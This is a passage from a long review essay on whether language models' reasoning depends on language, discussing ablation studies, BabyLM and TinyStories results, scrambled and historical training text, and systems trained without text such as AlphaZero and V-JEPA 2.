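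Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, had more success with a much larger set of stories, which covered moral intentions, economic games and indirect speech as well as false beliefs. They tested whether models use the same mechanisms to understand other minds and to understand pragmatics, which is what speakers mean beyond their literal words, as in sarcasm. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of test was correlated at 0.68. This could partly be because better models tend to do better at everything, but even after controlling for model size and type, accuracy on tests of other minds predicted accuracy on pragmatics tests better than general language ability did. They also ran experiments on the models' internal mechanisms, and they describe their results overall as suggestive evidence that the two abilities share mechanisms.

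If they are right, different parts of what people ordinarily call language depend on different mechanisms. Choosing the right verb ending would depend on one set, while recognising sarcasm would depend on mechanisms that also track what people believe. This fits the distinction between form and function better than a simple division between language and thought.

### What separate neurons can and cannot show

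The ablation results are good evidence that reasoning in these models is not the same process as grammar. If it were, the models could not have lost 20 points on language tasks and almost nothing on arithmetic, logic and social judgements. The results also count against Riley's argument that a language model with its language removed has nothing left.

Han and colleagues disabled only part of the models' language ability. Their method finds neurons that respond differently to two versions of an input, and it scores them only at the last token before the answer. This identifies neurons that determine the choice between "is" and "are", but it can miss neurons that help the model read any sentence, because these may respond equally to both versions or act on earlier tokens. The altered models could still read the questions, much as the three men in Varley's study had lost their grammar but still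 understood most single words. The experiment shows that models can reason while their grammar is impaired, but it does not show whether they can reason without using language at all.

The results support the prediction that capable models will have separate mechanisms, but not the stronger claim that they need them. Han and colleagues argue that separate mechanisms keep different kinds of work from interfering with one another. To predict the end of a detective novel, for example, a model may have to follow the grammar, work out the suspects' motives and judge whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons did all of this, training that improved one ability could damage another. Nothing in a model's training penalises it for using more neurons, so saving energy can't explain the separation, though it might in the brain.

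Han and colleagues liken the similarity between models and brains to that between the wings of bats and birds, which evolved separately. But models learn from text that people wrote, which weakens the comparison. That text might encourage some of the same divisions, since it often treats physical events, calculations and feelings differently. All six models also share the same general design, so they are not six independent cases. To show that separation is necessary, researchers would need to prevent it from developing and find that reasoning suffers.

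These results don't show that the models could have learned to reason without language. The neurons that add numbers and the neurons that make verbs agree both developed in a system trained mainly on text. A skill can be learned through language and later rely on separate neurons, as when someone learns chess from a book. Mahowald and colleagues think that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of functional competence. Instruction tuning may have contributed to the reasoning in Han's six models, but Hanna and colleagues found some separation in base models too.

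If a single mechanism handled both grammar and reasoning, improving a model's grammar should also improve its reasoning. Separate mechanisms make that less likely, and GPT-2 already shows that better grammar need not bring better reasoning. A single change in training, such as using more text or more weights, could still improve several mechanisms at once. Altering a finished model can only show how it works now, so to find out whether language is what teaches a model to reason, researchers have to change what it learns from.

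## Small models that master grammar but not reasoning

The simplest way to change a model's training data is to use less of it. If grammar is enough for general intelligence, a model that learns good grammar from only as much language as a child gets should also reason well. GPT-2, the control in Han's ablation study, got most of the grammar pairs right but very few of the reasoning ones, which suggests that grammar isn't enough. But GPT-2's developers weren't trying to get the most out of a limited amount of text. Teams in the BabyLM Challenge have tried to do that every year since 2023.

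### The rules of BabyLM

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for the current round. The training text is limited to 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in the Strict-Small track. A model can reread its text, but the total it reads, including repeats, may not exceed ten times the limit. A team that trains its model to copy the predictions of a larger one must also count the words that the larger model learned from.

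Teams may choose their own text. The 100 million words the organisers supply include 28.4 million from speech to and around children, 25.5 million from children's stories, 21.8 million from film subtitles and 15.3 million from a simplified version of Wikipedia.

Most of the tests work like BLiMP, comparing the probabilities a model gives to different pieces of text. The organisers had hoped to use more prompts, but *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on so little text don't reliably pick up a task from examples in a prompt. It cites evidence that the mechanism for this develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than these models read. Comparing probabilities avoids the problem, so a low score doesn't just mean that the model failed to follow instructions.

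### Grammar scores and reasoning scores

The 2026 workshop is due in late October, but teams' scores are already public. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the Strict-Small leaderboard as of 8 September. It lists two models from Yang and Zhu's team, one of which had the highest overall score, and the eight best from other teams.

| Test | What it measures | Score from guessing | Range of the ten models |
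|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Grammar | 50% | 67–73% |
| EWoK | Basic knowledge of the world | 50% | 50–56% |
| COMPS | Applying what is true of a category to a new member | 50% | 52–55% |
| Entity tracking | Where objects are after several moves | 20% | 17–29% |
| GlobalPIQA | Everyday physical sense | 37.5% | 36–41% |

In an EWoK-style question, the model should give "The glass broke" a higher probability after Ana drops a glass on stone than after she drops it on a pillow. In a COMPS-style question, it should infer that if a dax is a bird, a dax has wings. The entity-tracking test describes objects being put into boxes and taken out, and the model chooses among five statements about what a box now contains.

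Every model scored well above chance on grammar, but most scored within a few points of chance on everything else. The model with the best grammar score, 73.1%, had the worst entity tracking score, 16.6%. But *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that EWoK and entity tracking seem to be noisier tests than BLiMP, the grammar test, so small differences between models mean little.

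To see what goes wrong when a model has to track a change, Yang and colleagues also trained an extra component to choose between four candidate answers. It was almost perfect at matching words and handling swapped roles, but weak at telling an object's new state from its old one. If a key has moved from a drawer to a box, a model can still link "key" with "drawer" because the two words often occur together.

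A score of 73% is well below the 89% that people get on BLiMP, so the Strict-Small models haven't mastered grammar either. The Strict models train on ten times as much text and come closer. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on that track was 80.75% in early May. The child-scale model that scored 86% dates from before 2025, when the organisers began to limit how often models could reread their training text. That limit may account for some of the difference.

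The gap between grammar and knowledge was clearest in the 2025 round. Charpentier and colleagues found that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's language model Llama, but scores on EWoK mostly stayed within a few points of 50%. This suggests that grammar of this standard isn't enough to produce general knowledge and reasoning.

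BLiMP doesn't cover all of grammar, however. English speakers can say "Who do you wanna invite?" but not "Who do you wanna come?", where "who" is the person coming. *Do BabyLMs Wanna Learn Wanna Contraction?* (2026) reports that 24 BabyLM models were only modestly sensitive to this rule, whereas GPT-2 and BERT, an early language model from Google, followed it almost perfectly.

Papusoi and Nisioi (2025) found a flaw in the scoring software, which could give full marks to a system that assigned both sentences the same probability. They discovered it after noticing that a simple program that used only word frequencies did surprisingly well on the grammar tests. Neural networks rarely produce exact ties, so the flaw probably raised that program's score much more than the BabyLM models' scores.

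On one functional test, described by Charpentier and colleagues, models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the norms of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant. Children also see and handle things, and talk to people who respond, so the difference might come from experience other than language. Adding pictures hasn't closed the gap so far, since none of the entries trained on both images and text beat the organisers' own models. That may be partly because teams had to use image data that the organisers had already processed.

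### Tiny models that write stories

BabyLM models learn from a mixture of conversation, fiction and encyclopedia articles. In *TinyStories*, Microsoft researchers Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether a very small model could learn English from text that covered a much narrower range of subjects. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. To vary the stories, they drew a verb, a noun and an adjective at random from a list of about 1,500 words and asked for a story containing all three. They sometimes also asked for a plot twist or an unhappy ending.

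The small models had between about 1 million and 80 million weights. One with 28 million continued a story that begins with Jane tasting Tom's soup and making a face. In its continuation, Jane says the soup is too bitter, and Tom apologises and offers her bread and cheese. Given the same opening, the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, had Tom tell Jane that soup "has to be fresh like your daughter".

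Some of the models could also make simple inferences. Eldan and Li gave them a story in which Lily likes cats and dogs and asks her mother for a dog, but her mother refuses. The story ended with the words "so instead she asked". A model with 33 million weights continued "her dad for a cat", while one with 2.5 million had Lily ask her mother for a dog again. The smaller model correctly sent a tired girl to bed, but it had a character called Alice introduce herself as Daisy. It also wrote a story in which a girl stuck at the top of a ladder reaches the bottom by climbing up.

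These models show that fluent English needs far fewer weights than people had supposed, at least when the subject matter is narrow. The better ones could also reason within the world of the stories, so the models are not examples of grammar without reasoning. But the stories involve little besides families, pets and toys, so competence in them falls far short of reasoning across many subjects.

TinyStories is also poor evidence about how much a child could learn from language. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories after training on an enormous amount of text, so the stories contain some of what those models had learned, in an unusually clean form. Each action in the stories has a clear reason, whereas a child hears unfinished sentences and half-explained events.

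### Which abilities appear first

Eldan and Li measured how the models' writing improved with size. They gave each model about 50 story openings, generated ten continuations of each, and had GPT-4 mark them out of ten as if a student had written them. Consistency is how well the continuation fits the opening. The four small models below all have eight layers, the successive stages in which a model processes text.

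| Model | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million weights | 6.1 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 2.5 million weights | 7.2 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| 8.3 million weights | 7.7 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| 28 million weights | 8.3 | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 8.2 |

Eldan and Li conclude that small models can master grammar, while consistency and creativity emerge only in larger ones. Their figures support this for creativity more than for consistency. They rescaled each score so that the worst model gets 0% and GPT-4 gets 100%. The smallest model in the table scores 41% for grammar and 27% for consistency, but the next one scores 66% and 62%, and the largest 91% and 87%. Apart from the smallest model, grammar and consistency improve almost together. Creativity lags, at 74% in the model with 28 million weights.

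Grammar's lead was clearer during training, when its score levelled off before the other two. But the scores depend on GPT-4's judgement, and a story can fit its opening without much reasoning.

Whether a model learns facts or reasoning first can depend on its shape as well as its size. Eldan and Li found that knowledge of facts depended more on a model's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token, while keeping track of a story depended more on how many layers it had. A wide model with a single layer got some facts right but lost track of the characters in every test. The narrowest model got every fact wrong but sometimes kept track of the characters.

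BabyLM teams must submit copies of their models saved at intervals during training, so researchers can track several abilities over time. Charpentier and colleagues found that BLiMP scores rose as the models trained on more text. EWoK scores generally rose too, but stayed within a narrow band near 50%. The ability to form the past tense of invented verbs didn't change for the first 10 to 50 million words and then began to improve, so even the parts of formal competence develop at different times.

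Entity-tracking scores in the Strict track started high, fell and then rose again. A model trained on almost no text can't be tracking objects from box to box, so its early score probably comes from some superficial feature of the answers, such as their length. This makes the later rise harder to interpret.

In much larger models, grammar seems to develop first. Mahowald and colleagues argue that strong formal competence appears in models about the size of GPT-2 or BERT and then levels off, while functional competence improves less consistently with size. For example, GPT-3's sentences about the meaning of life made more sense than GPT-2's.

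### Too few weights or too little text

BabyLM models might reason badly just because they are small, in which case we could learn little from their failures about whether mastering grammar is enough for reasoning. A model can be small because it has few weights or because it was trained on little text, and the evidence differs for each.

Larger models don't seem to do much better when trained on the same text. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), models with 58 million to 705 million weights were all trained on 10 million words of BabyLM text. They scored from 13% to 25% on entity tracking, around the 20% expected from guessing. One of the smallest models scored 23% on the main test, compared with 17% and 24% for two of the largest. The pattern is similar on EWoK, a test of world knowledge. In *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026), models with 12, 31 and 124 million weights scored 49%, 49%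 and 51%, although they also differed in design.

A small model can evidently do some reasoning if it is trained on text that is simple and explicit enough. Eldan and Li's model, with 33 million weights and eight layers, correctly answered most of their questions about facts, inferences and context, and did better than the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2.

The remaining possibility is that BabyLM models were trained on too little text. This is harder to test because more text usually adds facts and examples of both grammar and reasoning at the same time. Extra weights may also not help until a model has enough training text, so the results for larger BabyLM models don't show what would happen if weights and text increased together.

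To separate these explanations, researchers could train models of several sizes on two kinds of text, in amounts ranging from what a child encounters to far more. Both kinds would have the same sentence structures, but only one would make ordinary sense. For example, the ordinary text might include "The boy dropped the glass and it broke", and the nonsense text "The cloud folded the lesson and it sneezed". If large models trained on plenty of nonsense text had excellent grammar but still reasoned no better than chance, size could not explain the failure, and grammar would clearly not be enough for reasoning. If their reasoning improved anyway, the small models' failures would be little evidence that grammar is not enough.

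BabyLM researchers have carried out parts of this design. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* compares models trained on the BabyLM text with models trained on the same number of words from Britannica. In the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop*, Velasco and Roque (2025) trained models with 28 million to 500 million weights on either original or simplified text. Simpler text helped with grammar, while more complex text helped with world knowledge and entity tracking. This suggests that the best text for learning grammar isn't the best for learning about the world. But neither comparison isolates the effect of content, because simplifying a text mainly changes its wording, and an encyclopedia differs from children's speech in both wording and content. To isolate that effect, researchers have to change a text's content while keeping its grammar the same.

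## Altering the training text to separate linguistic form from cultural content

Either the form of text or its content could explain why language models learn so much from it. Language consists of separate words that combine by rules, so the same three words give both "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary". Text also contains what people have found out over thousands of years about arithmetic, diseases and one another. If form matters more, a model trained on well-structured text that contains little knowledge should still become good at reasoning, whereas if content matters more, a model's abilities should depend mainly on the knowledge recorded in its training text.

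Lupyan and colleagues think linguistic form and cultural content both matter and are hard to separate. A word is a compact label, which makes an abstract idea easier to remember and to combine with others. They cite experiments in which people learned a category more easily when it had a name, even though the examples were the same. But a vocabulary is also the work of generations of speakers, who settled which distinctions are worth naming. On this account, human intelligence depends more on what each person inherits culturally than on the power of individual brains, and language models benefit from the same inheritance.

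Lupyan and colleagues point out that an untrained network can hardly relate "Mary loves John" to "John loves Mary", and that this ability appears as the network learns from text. Many theorists had thought that a learner must have the ability before it can acquire a language. The finding is evidence that exposure to language can create a general skill, but it doesn't show whether the skill comes from the structure of sentences or from what they describe.

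### Models as cultural technologies

The psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik attribute what language models can do almost entirely to the content of their training text. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), they compare the models with writing, print and libraries, which pass on what people have discovered without discovering anything themselves. They argue that asking whether such a model is intelligent is like asking whether a library is. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, 2025) extends the comparison to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what many people know into a form that others can use, but which people don't regard as intelligent individuals.

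Yiu and colleagues tested the idea by asking children and models to choose a tool for an unusual purpose. For example, to draw a circle without a compass, they could pick a ruler, which people associate with drawing, or a teapot, which has a round base. Children usually recognized that the teapot would work, while the models of the time were less reliable. Those models are several generations old, so the result is only weak evidence about what current ones can do. The reasoning is still useful, because a system that only passes on culture should do worse when the answer is not a familiar association.

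Lupyan and colleagues agree that models depend on the work of countless people, but they add that people do too. A system can therefore inherit most of its ideas and still be a mind rather than a library, if it can use an inherited idea on a problem that nobody has written about, which a library can't do by itself.

### Scrambling the words

Researchers have tried to measure the contribution of linguistic form by disrupting it in the training text. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words within each sentence of text from books and Wikipedia. They then trained versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that learns by filling in hidden words, on the shuffled text. A shuffled sentence about a dog biting a postman still mentions the dog, the bite and the postman, but no longer indicates who bit whom.

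Each model then received a little more training on ordinary sentences for each test. The model trained on shuffled text scored only a few points lower than the normal one at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but it fell much further behind at judging whether sentences were grammatical. A control model, trained on words drawn at random according to how common they are, generally did much worse than the shuffled model, so the shuffled model must have learned something useful from which words appear together in a sentence.

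The model had a chance to learn about word order during the extra training, which used normal sentences, so its results don't show that order hardly matters. *Word Order Does Matter* (Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2022) identified another source of clues about order. The words were shuffled before the software split them into tokens, so the fragments of a long word stayed in sequence and gave the model some information about which positions were next to each other. Many of the tests also required little knowledge of word order. Two sentences that share most of their words often agree, and a model can exploit that overlap without working out who did what.

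Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) avoided the extra training in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on BabyLM text altered by rules that no human language is known to follow. Some versions shuffled each sentence at random. Others reordered each sentence by a fixed scheme based on its length, reversed part or all of it, or moved the marker of a singular or plural verb four places later.

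The main measure for comparing the models was perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty per token. An average penalty of 4.6 gives a perplexity of about 100, the same as if the model were always choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered languages. Random shuffling made learning hardest, while reversing sentences and displacing verb markers caused much less difficulty.

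The fixed schemes are more informative than the random ones. Random shuffling destroys content along with form, because nobody can recover who did what to whom. A fixed scheme preserves all the content, since anyone who knows the rule can restore the original sentence, but the models still had trouble with it. The arrangement of a text can therefore make it hard for a model to learn, even when all the right information is there.

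*Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison across several languages. A small GPT-2 usually learned a real language more easily than altered versions of it, but its scores did not cleanly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones, so the results don't show that models share people's sense of what a language can be. Both studies measured how well models predict text and handle its structure, but neither tested whether a model trained on a scrambled language would reason worse about money or falling objects.

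### Music, brackets and code

Another approach is to start with structure that has no verbal content. *Learning Music Helps You Read* (Papadimitriou and Jurafsky, 2020) trained a network on something other than Spanish, then trained only its word representations on Spanish, keeping all other weights fixed, and measured its perplexity. Anything useful that the fixed weights contributed had to come from the earlier material.

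A network trained first on piano music reached roughly half the perplexity of one trained first on random words. Java code and strings of matched brackets helped even more, though less than another human language did. The brackets are the clearest case because they don't describe anything. A network can learn from them only that an opening bracket needs a closing one, possibly much later in the string, similar to how "keys" needs "are" in "The keys on the cabinet are".

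Papadimitriou and Jurafsky also compared brackets that nest inside one another, as clauses do, with pairs that may cross. The two kinds helped about equally. The network seems to have benefited from learning to link distant items, whether or not the links formed a hierarchy.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) gave more modern models a similar head start. The largest had a billion weights and learned from about 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. When it was first trained briefly on a suitable artificial language, it needed a third fewer tokens in total to predict text equally well, and it generalised better on tests of grammar. Some of the attention heads it developed on the artificial language remained important for its grammar afterwards.

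These benefits come from form without content, but they are limited to learning language. A billion-weight model that needs a third less text to learn grammar has not become better at deciding whether a rubber duck floats. The results support a modest version of the first explanation, in which structure prepares a network to learn from whatever text it is trained on next.

For *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) trained models on different mixtures of code and English. In one series they replaced some of the English with code, keeping the total amount of text the same, and in the other they kept all the English and added code. A larger share of code improved performance on arithmetic and on tasks that require a structured answer, such as turning a sentence into a logical formula. It could also make models worse at grammar,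 word forms and general knowledge.

Code differs from English in both form and content, so this comparison can't show which of them improved the arithmetic. The strict syntax of programming languages may have helped, but so may the content, because programs are written procedures and public code contains many worked solutions to numerical problems.

### Which documents influence an answer

Researchers can also estimate which parts of the training text a model relies on without changing the text. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They took five million documents from the pretraining text and used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's answer would change if a given document had counted for slightly more or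 less in training. Retraining the model without each document in turn would be more direct, but it would take far too much computation.

Some questions asked for facts, and others required simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For the factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the correct answer, and these documents differed from question to question. For the mathematical questions, the most influential documents almost never contained the answer. A document that influenced one slope problem tended to influence others with different numbers, and many of these documents showed how to do the calculation, in a formula or a piece of code.

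This is good evidence that models don't answer such questions by finding a stored solution. The documents were only a small sample of the training text, so some answers could have been elsewhere in it, but the same sample contained the answers to many factual questions. However, the method is approximate, and the mathematics questions were easy enough to solve with a standard procedure.

The finding favours form over content less than it might seem to, because the slope formula is itself a human discovery that the model inherited. Ruis and colleagues show that models can inherit methods as well as facts, and a method is more useful because it works on numbers that nobody has tried before. That fits the cultural-technology view of where a model's abilities come from, but it weakens the comparison with a library, which doesn't apply the formulas in its books.

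### Models that stop in 1930

Using old books changes the content more directly. English grammar has changed little since 1930, but text from before then contains no antibiotics, computers or moon landings. The model has to be trained on old text from the start. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that asking a current model to pretend it is 1930 does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question.

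In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation on text from the web. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language comprehension and numeracy. It did worse on knowledge, though removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

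The remaining gap may come partly from bad scans, because the software that transcribed the old text from paper garbled many pages. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues trained models on the same old texts, transcribed either by people or by conventional software. The models trained on the software's transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently, averaged over 63 tests. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. Much of the difference between an old and a modern model could therefore come from spelling errors rather than from what the old writers knew.

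Other teams have chosen earlier cutoffs. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all from digitised books in Harvard's library. They compared it with other historical models and two modern ones on school science questions and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing would score about 25% on each test.

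| Base model | Latest training text | Weights | Easier science | Harder science | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30% | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% | 32% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% | 36% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% | 50% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% | 28% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% | 66% |

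The historical models improve steadily as their cutoffs get later, but they also get larger in the same order, so the table can't separate the effect of richer content from that of size. Talkie is a better guide, because it slightly outscores the largest GPT-2 on all three tests even though, apart from accidental leaks, it was trained on nothing written after 1930. Common sense about everyday scenes evidently doesn't require modern text. However, Talkie has about eight times as many weights as that GPT-2, and Qwen3-4B, a much more recent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, easily beats Talkie with fewer than a third as many.

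Similar scores in numeracy don't show that linguistic form is enough for arithmetic either. People had been writing arithmetic textbooks for centuries before 1931, so the training text for both Talkie and its twin contained the relevant discoveries. A historical cutoff removes only recent content, and most of what a model needs for common-sense reasoning is far older.

### Leaks from the future

These experiments depend on keeping later text out, which is hard. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction and footnotes. When someone asked an early version of Talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed his legislation. The larger version can also give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. The problem also occurs outside English. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model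 of classical Chinese, mentions an independent project whose text supposedly predated 1424, but the project's author later found eighteenth-century editorial material in 19% of the documents.

Training a model to hold a conversation can introduce more modern influence. Levine and colleagues used versions of Claude to judge Talkie's replies and converse with it, and they acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour. One version of Talkie started to answer in the numbered lists typical of modern websites. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by limiting each training reply to words from an old source passage and a short list of common words such as "the".

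They also tested how well historical models could predict descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. They gave each model a short, dated description of each event and divided the total penalty by the length of the text. Events after their cutoffs were harder for the historical models to predict, whereas a modern version of Llama showed no such change. This confirms that the cutoffs had an effect, but an average can hide a few leaked facts, which may be all a model needs to "rediscover" something.

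### Reaching later ideas

If models can go beyond the content they inherit, a historical model should be able to learn things that the people who wrote its training text never knew. Levine and colleagues tested this with Python, a programming language first released in 1991. They showed models random Python functions as examples, asked them to write new ones, and allowed 100 attempts at each problem. The historical models did far worse than models trained on the web, but they improved slowly as they got larger.

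Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing only a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some grasp of inverse operations. But the evidence is weak, because a model that makes small random changes will sometimes make the right one in 100 attempts. The results do show that a model can copy the pattern of an unfamiliar formal language closely enough to produce working code.

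Physics is a much harder test. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on everything known by 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, describes an attempt by the independent researcher Michael Hla. He trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift.

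The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It usually failed, and much of its output imitated the language of old physics without connecting the phenomena. This is weak evidence either way. A single good sentence among many bad ones may be luck, especially when the researcher has chosen which observations to present. But the failures don't show that language models can't make discoveries, because Hla's GPT-1900 scores no better than guessing on the harder school science questions in the table, and we wouldn't expect a person who couldn't answer those to discover relativity.

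In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, divides discovery into stages. He accepts that a modern model could plausibly derive the consequences of general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. But he argues that it couldn't propose those assumptions itself, because Einstein had too few observations to generalise from and the assumptions didn't follow from earlier theory. He thinks a model would need something like a physical simulation of the world to propose them, rather than greater size.

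张 describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned to predict the planets' orbits, but when the researchers examined what it had learned, they found a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has recovered the process behind its data. Lupyan and colleagues expect a powerful enough learner to recover that process, and they could reply that this model had no language and so lacked the abstractions, such as "force" and "mass", that scientists had to invent.

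Current models have done better in mathematics. In May 2026, an AI system disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. Mullainathan called this a genuine conceptual advance because the system had introduced some small new abstractions, though it also combined ideas from existing papers. Such a system seems to do more than pass on culture, but it had inherited modern mathematics before it added anything, as had every mathematician who tried the problem.

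### What remains mixed together

Grammar and the ability to predict text depend heavily on form. A network learns them faster if it first trains on meaningless brackets, and more slowly if a fixed rule scrambles the sentences. Factual knowledge depends on content, as Talkie's weaker knowledge and the documents that influence models' answers to factual questions indicate. The evidence is least clear for reasoning, the ability that matters most here. Ruis and colleagues found that models learn general procedures, but the models learned those procedures from written content.

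Even training large models on grammatical nonsense wouldn't fully separate linguistic form from cultural content, because some of the most useful content is part of the language itself. Ordinary English words such as "seven", "because" and "unless" carry ready-made abstractions. Researchers who keep these words and their normal uses also keep some of the cultural content, but replacing the words with nonsense would change the form too.

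## AI systems trained without language

A more drastic way to test what language contributes is to train AI systems without it. Many neural networks learn from board games, video or grids of coloured squares, without any text. If one of them could reason about as wide a range of subjects as a language model can, that would show that AI does not need language to become general, but Rothschild argues that none of them can.

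### Rothschild's argument

Rothschild notes that the language models built so far draw reasonable conclusions about physical, social and mathematical situations. Networks trained without language can recognise faces, steer cars or play go, but each does only one such task. He doesn't think these networks had to be this narrow, since infants and animals reason about several subjects without words.

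He attributes the difference to the work that language saves. To predict what will happen in a street scene, a system has to pick out what matters, such as a man, a lock and a bicycle, and ignore what doesn't, such as the pattern of the paving. Only then can it infer that the owner will be walking home. Whoever writes "your bicycle has been stolen" has already picked out what matters, so a network that learns from text has an easier problem.

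Rothschild uses the bicycle example to estimate how much less data a sentence takes than video. He assumes video of the quality of a low-definition call, which takes about 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits, per second, so fifteen seconds take 12,000,000 bits. He gives 192 bits for the sentence, but this counts only its 24 letters, at 8 bits each, and leaves out the spaces. All 28 characters take 224 bits. The correction hardly matters, because the video is still more than 50,000 times as large.

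Size is only part of the explanation. An hour of film of a blank wall is easy to predict, however many pixels it contains. Rothschild accepts in a footnote that the difficulty depends on how probable the different continuations are, as well as how many there are. A street is hard to predict because leaves, shadows and passers-by keep changing in ways unrelated to the theft.

Rothschild thinks that language makes general inference practical for a computer because it is compact and can also describe nearly anything people care about. Compactness alone is not enough. Chess notation, for example, is very compact but can't describe anything outside chess.

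Rothschild would give up his claim if a system trained without language could continue videos with a sound grasp of causes, agents and numbers, learn new games as quickly as people do, or perform any other task that seems to need strong general reasoning. He drafted the argument in 2024, and in a May 2026 note he writes that newer video systems would call for discussion but would not significantly change the argument.

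### Learning by self-play

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became extremely strong at go and chess by playing against itself. It used no text in training and needs none to play. Rothschild points out that it also relies on a conventional search program, which looks ahead through possible moves.

Board games suit this kind of learning because a player has a limited number of moves, a short code can record every position exactly, and there is a clear winner. That partly supports Rothschild's explanation, because a diagram of a chess position leaves out the grain of the wood and the expression on the opponent's face, so AlphaZero too gets its problems with the irrelevant detail removed. But the diagram isn't language, which suggests that the benefit comes from a good compact description, whether or not it is in words.

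AlphaZero's skill does not carry over to games it has never practised. According to Rothschild, a system typically needs hundreds of hours of practice to play a video game to a high standard, while a person needs far less. He doesn't see the amount of practice as a failing, since language models also need much more text than a person does. He wants a system that, after any amount of training, can learn an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person does. People learn new games quickly because they already know about objects, tools and other players' goals.

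A network that has only ever played go had no chance to learn what different games have in common, so its failure to play other games is weak evidence about what is possible without language. A better test would be a system that practises on thousands of varied games and then tries a new one. Rothschild says no system could learn a new game this way as fast as a person, even though companies had put a lot of research into video games.

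### Learning from video

Video covers many more subjects than a board game. V-JEPA 2, from Meta, learned from over a million hours of internet video. The training software hid parts of each clip, and the network predicted an abstract summary of what was missing. Because it did not have to reproduce the pixels, it could ignore details such as the exact movement of every leaf. It therefore learned for itself to leave out irrelevant detail. On Rothschild's account, leaving out such detail is the main thing language does for a language model.

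The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 correctly identified the movement in a clip 77.3% of the time. When it predicted what someone in a kitchen would do next, the right action was among its top five guesses about 40% of the time. After researchers trained it on fewer than 62 hours of robot video, it could plan the movements of a real robot arm for tasks it had not been trained on.

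*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a system whose main training used only videos and still images. It also learned from robot recordings, which had no labels. The researchers introduced language for other tasks. They added small classifiers, which learn category names from labelled examples, to test how well the system recognised movements and predicted kitchen actions. They also attached a language model so that the system could answer questions about videos. The system planned the robot's actions without the classifiers or the language model.

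V-JEPA 2 shows real abstraction without language, but over a narrow range. The robot picked up and moved objects, and it worked towards intermediate goals that people had set. None of these tests required counting or working out what the person in the kitchen believes. V-JEPA 2 therefore doesn't meet Rothschild's condition for video, but it weakens his explanation a little by showing that a network can learn to discard irrelevant detail from video, at least for physical movement.

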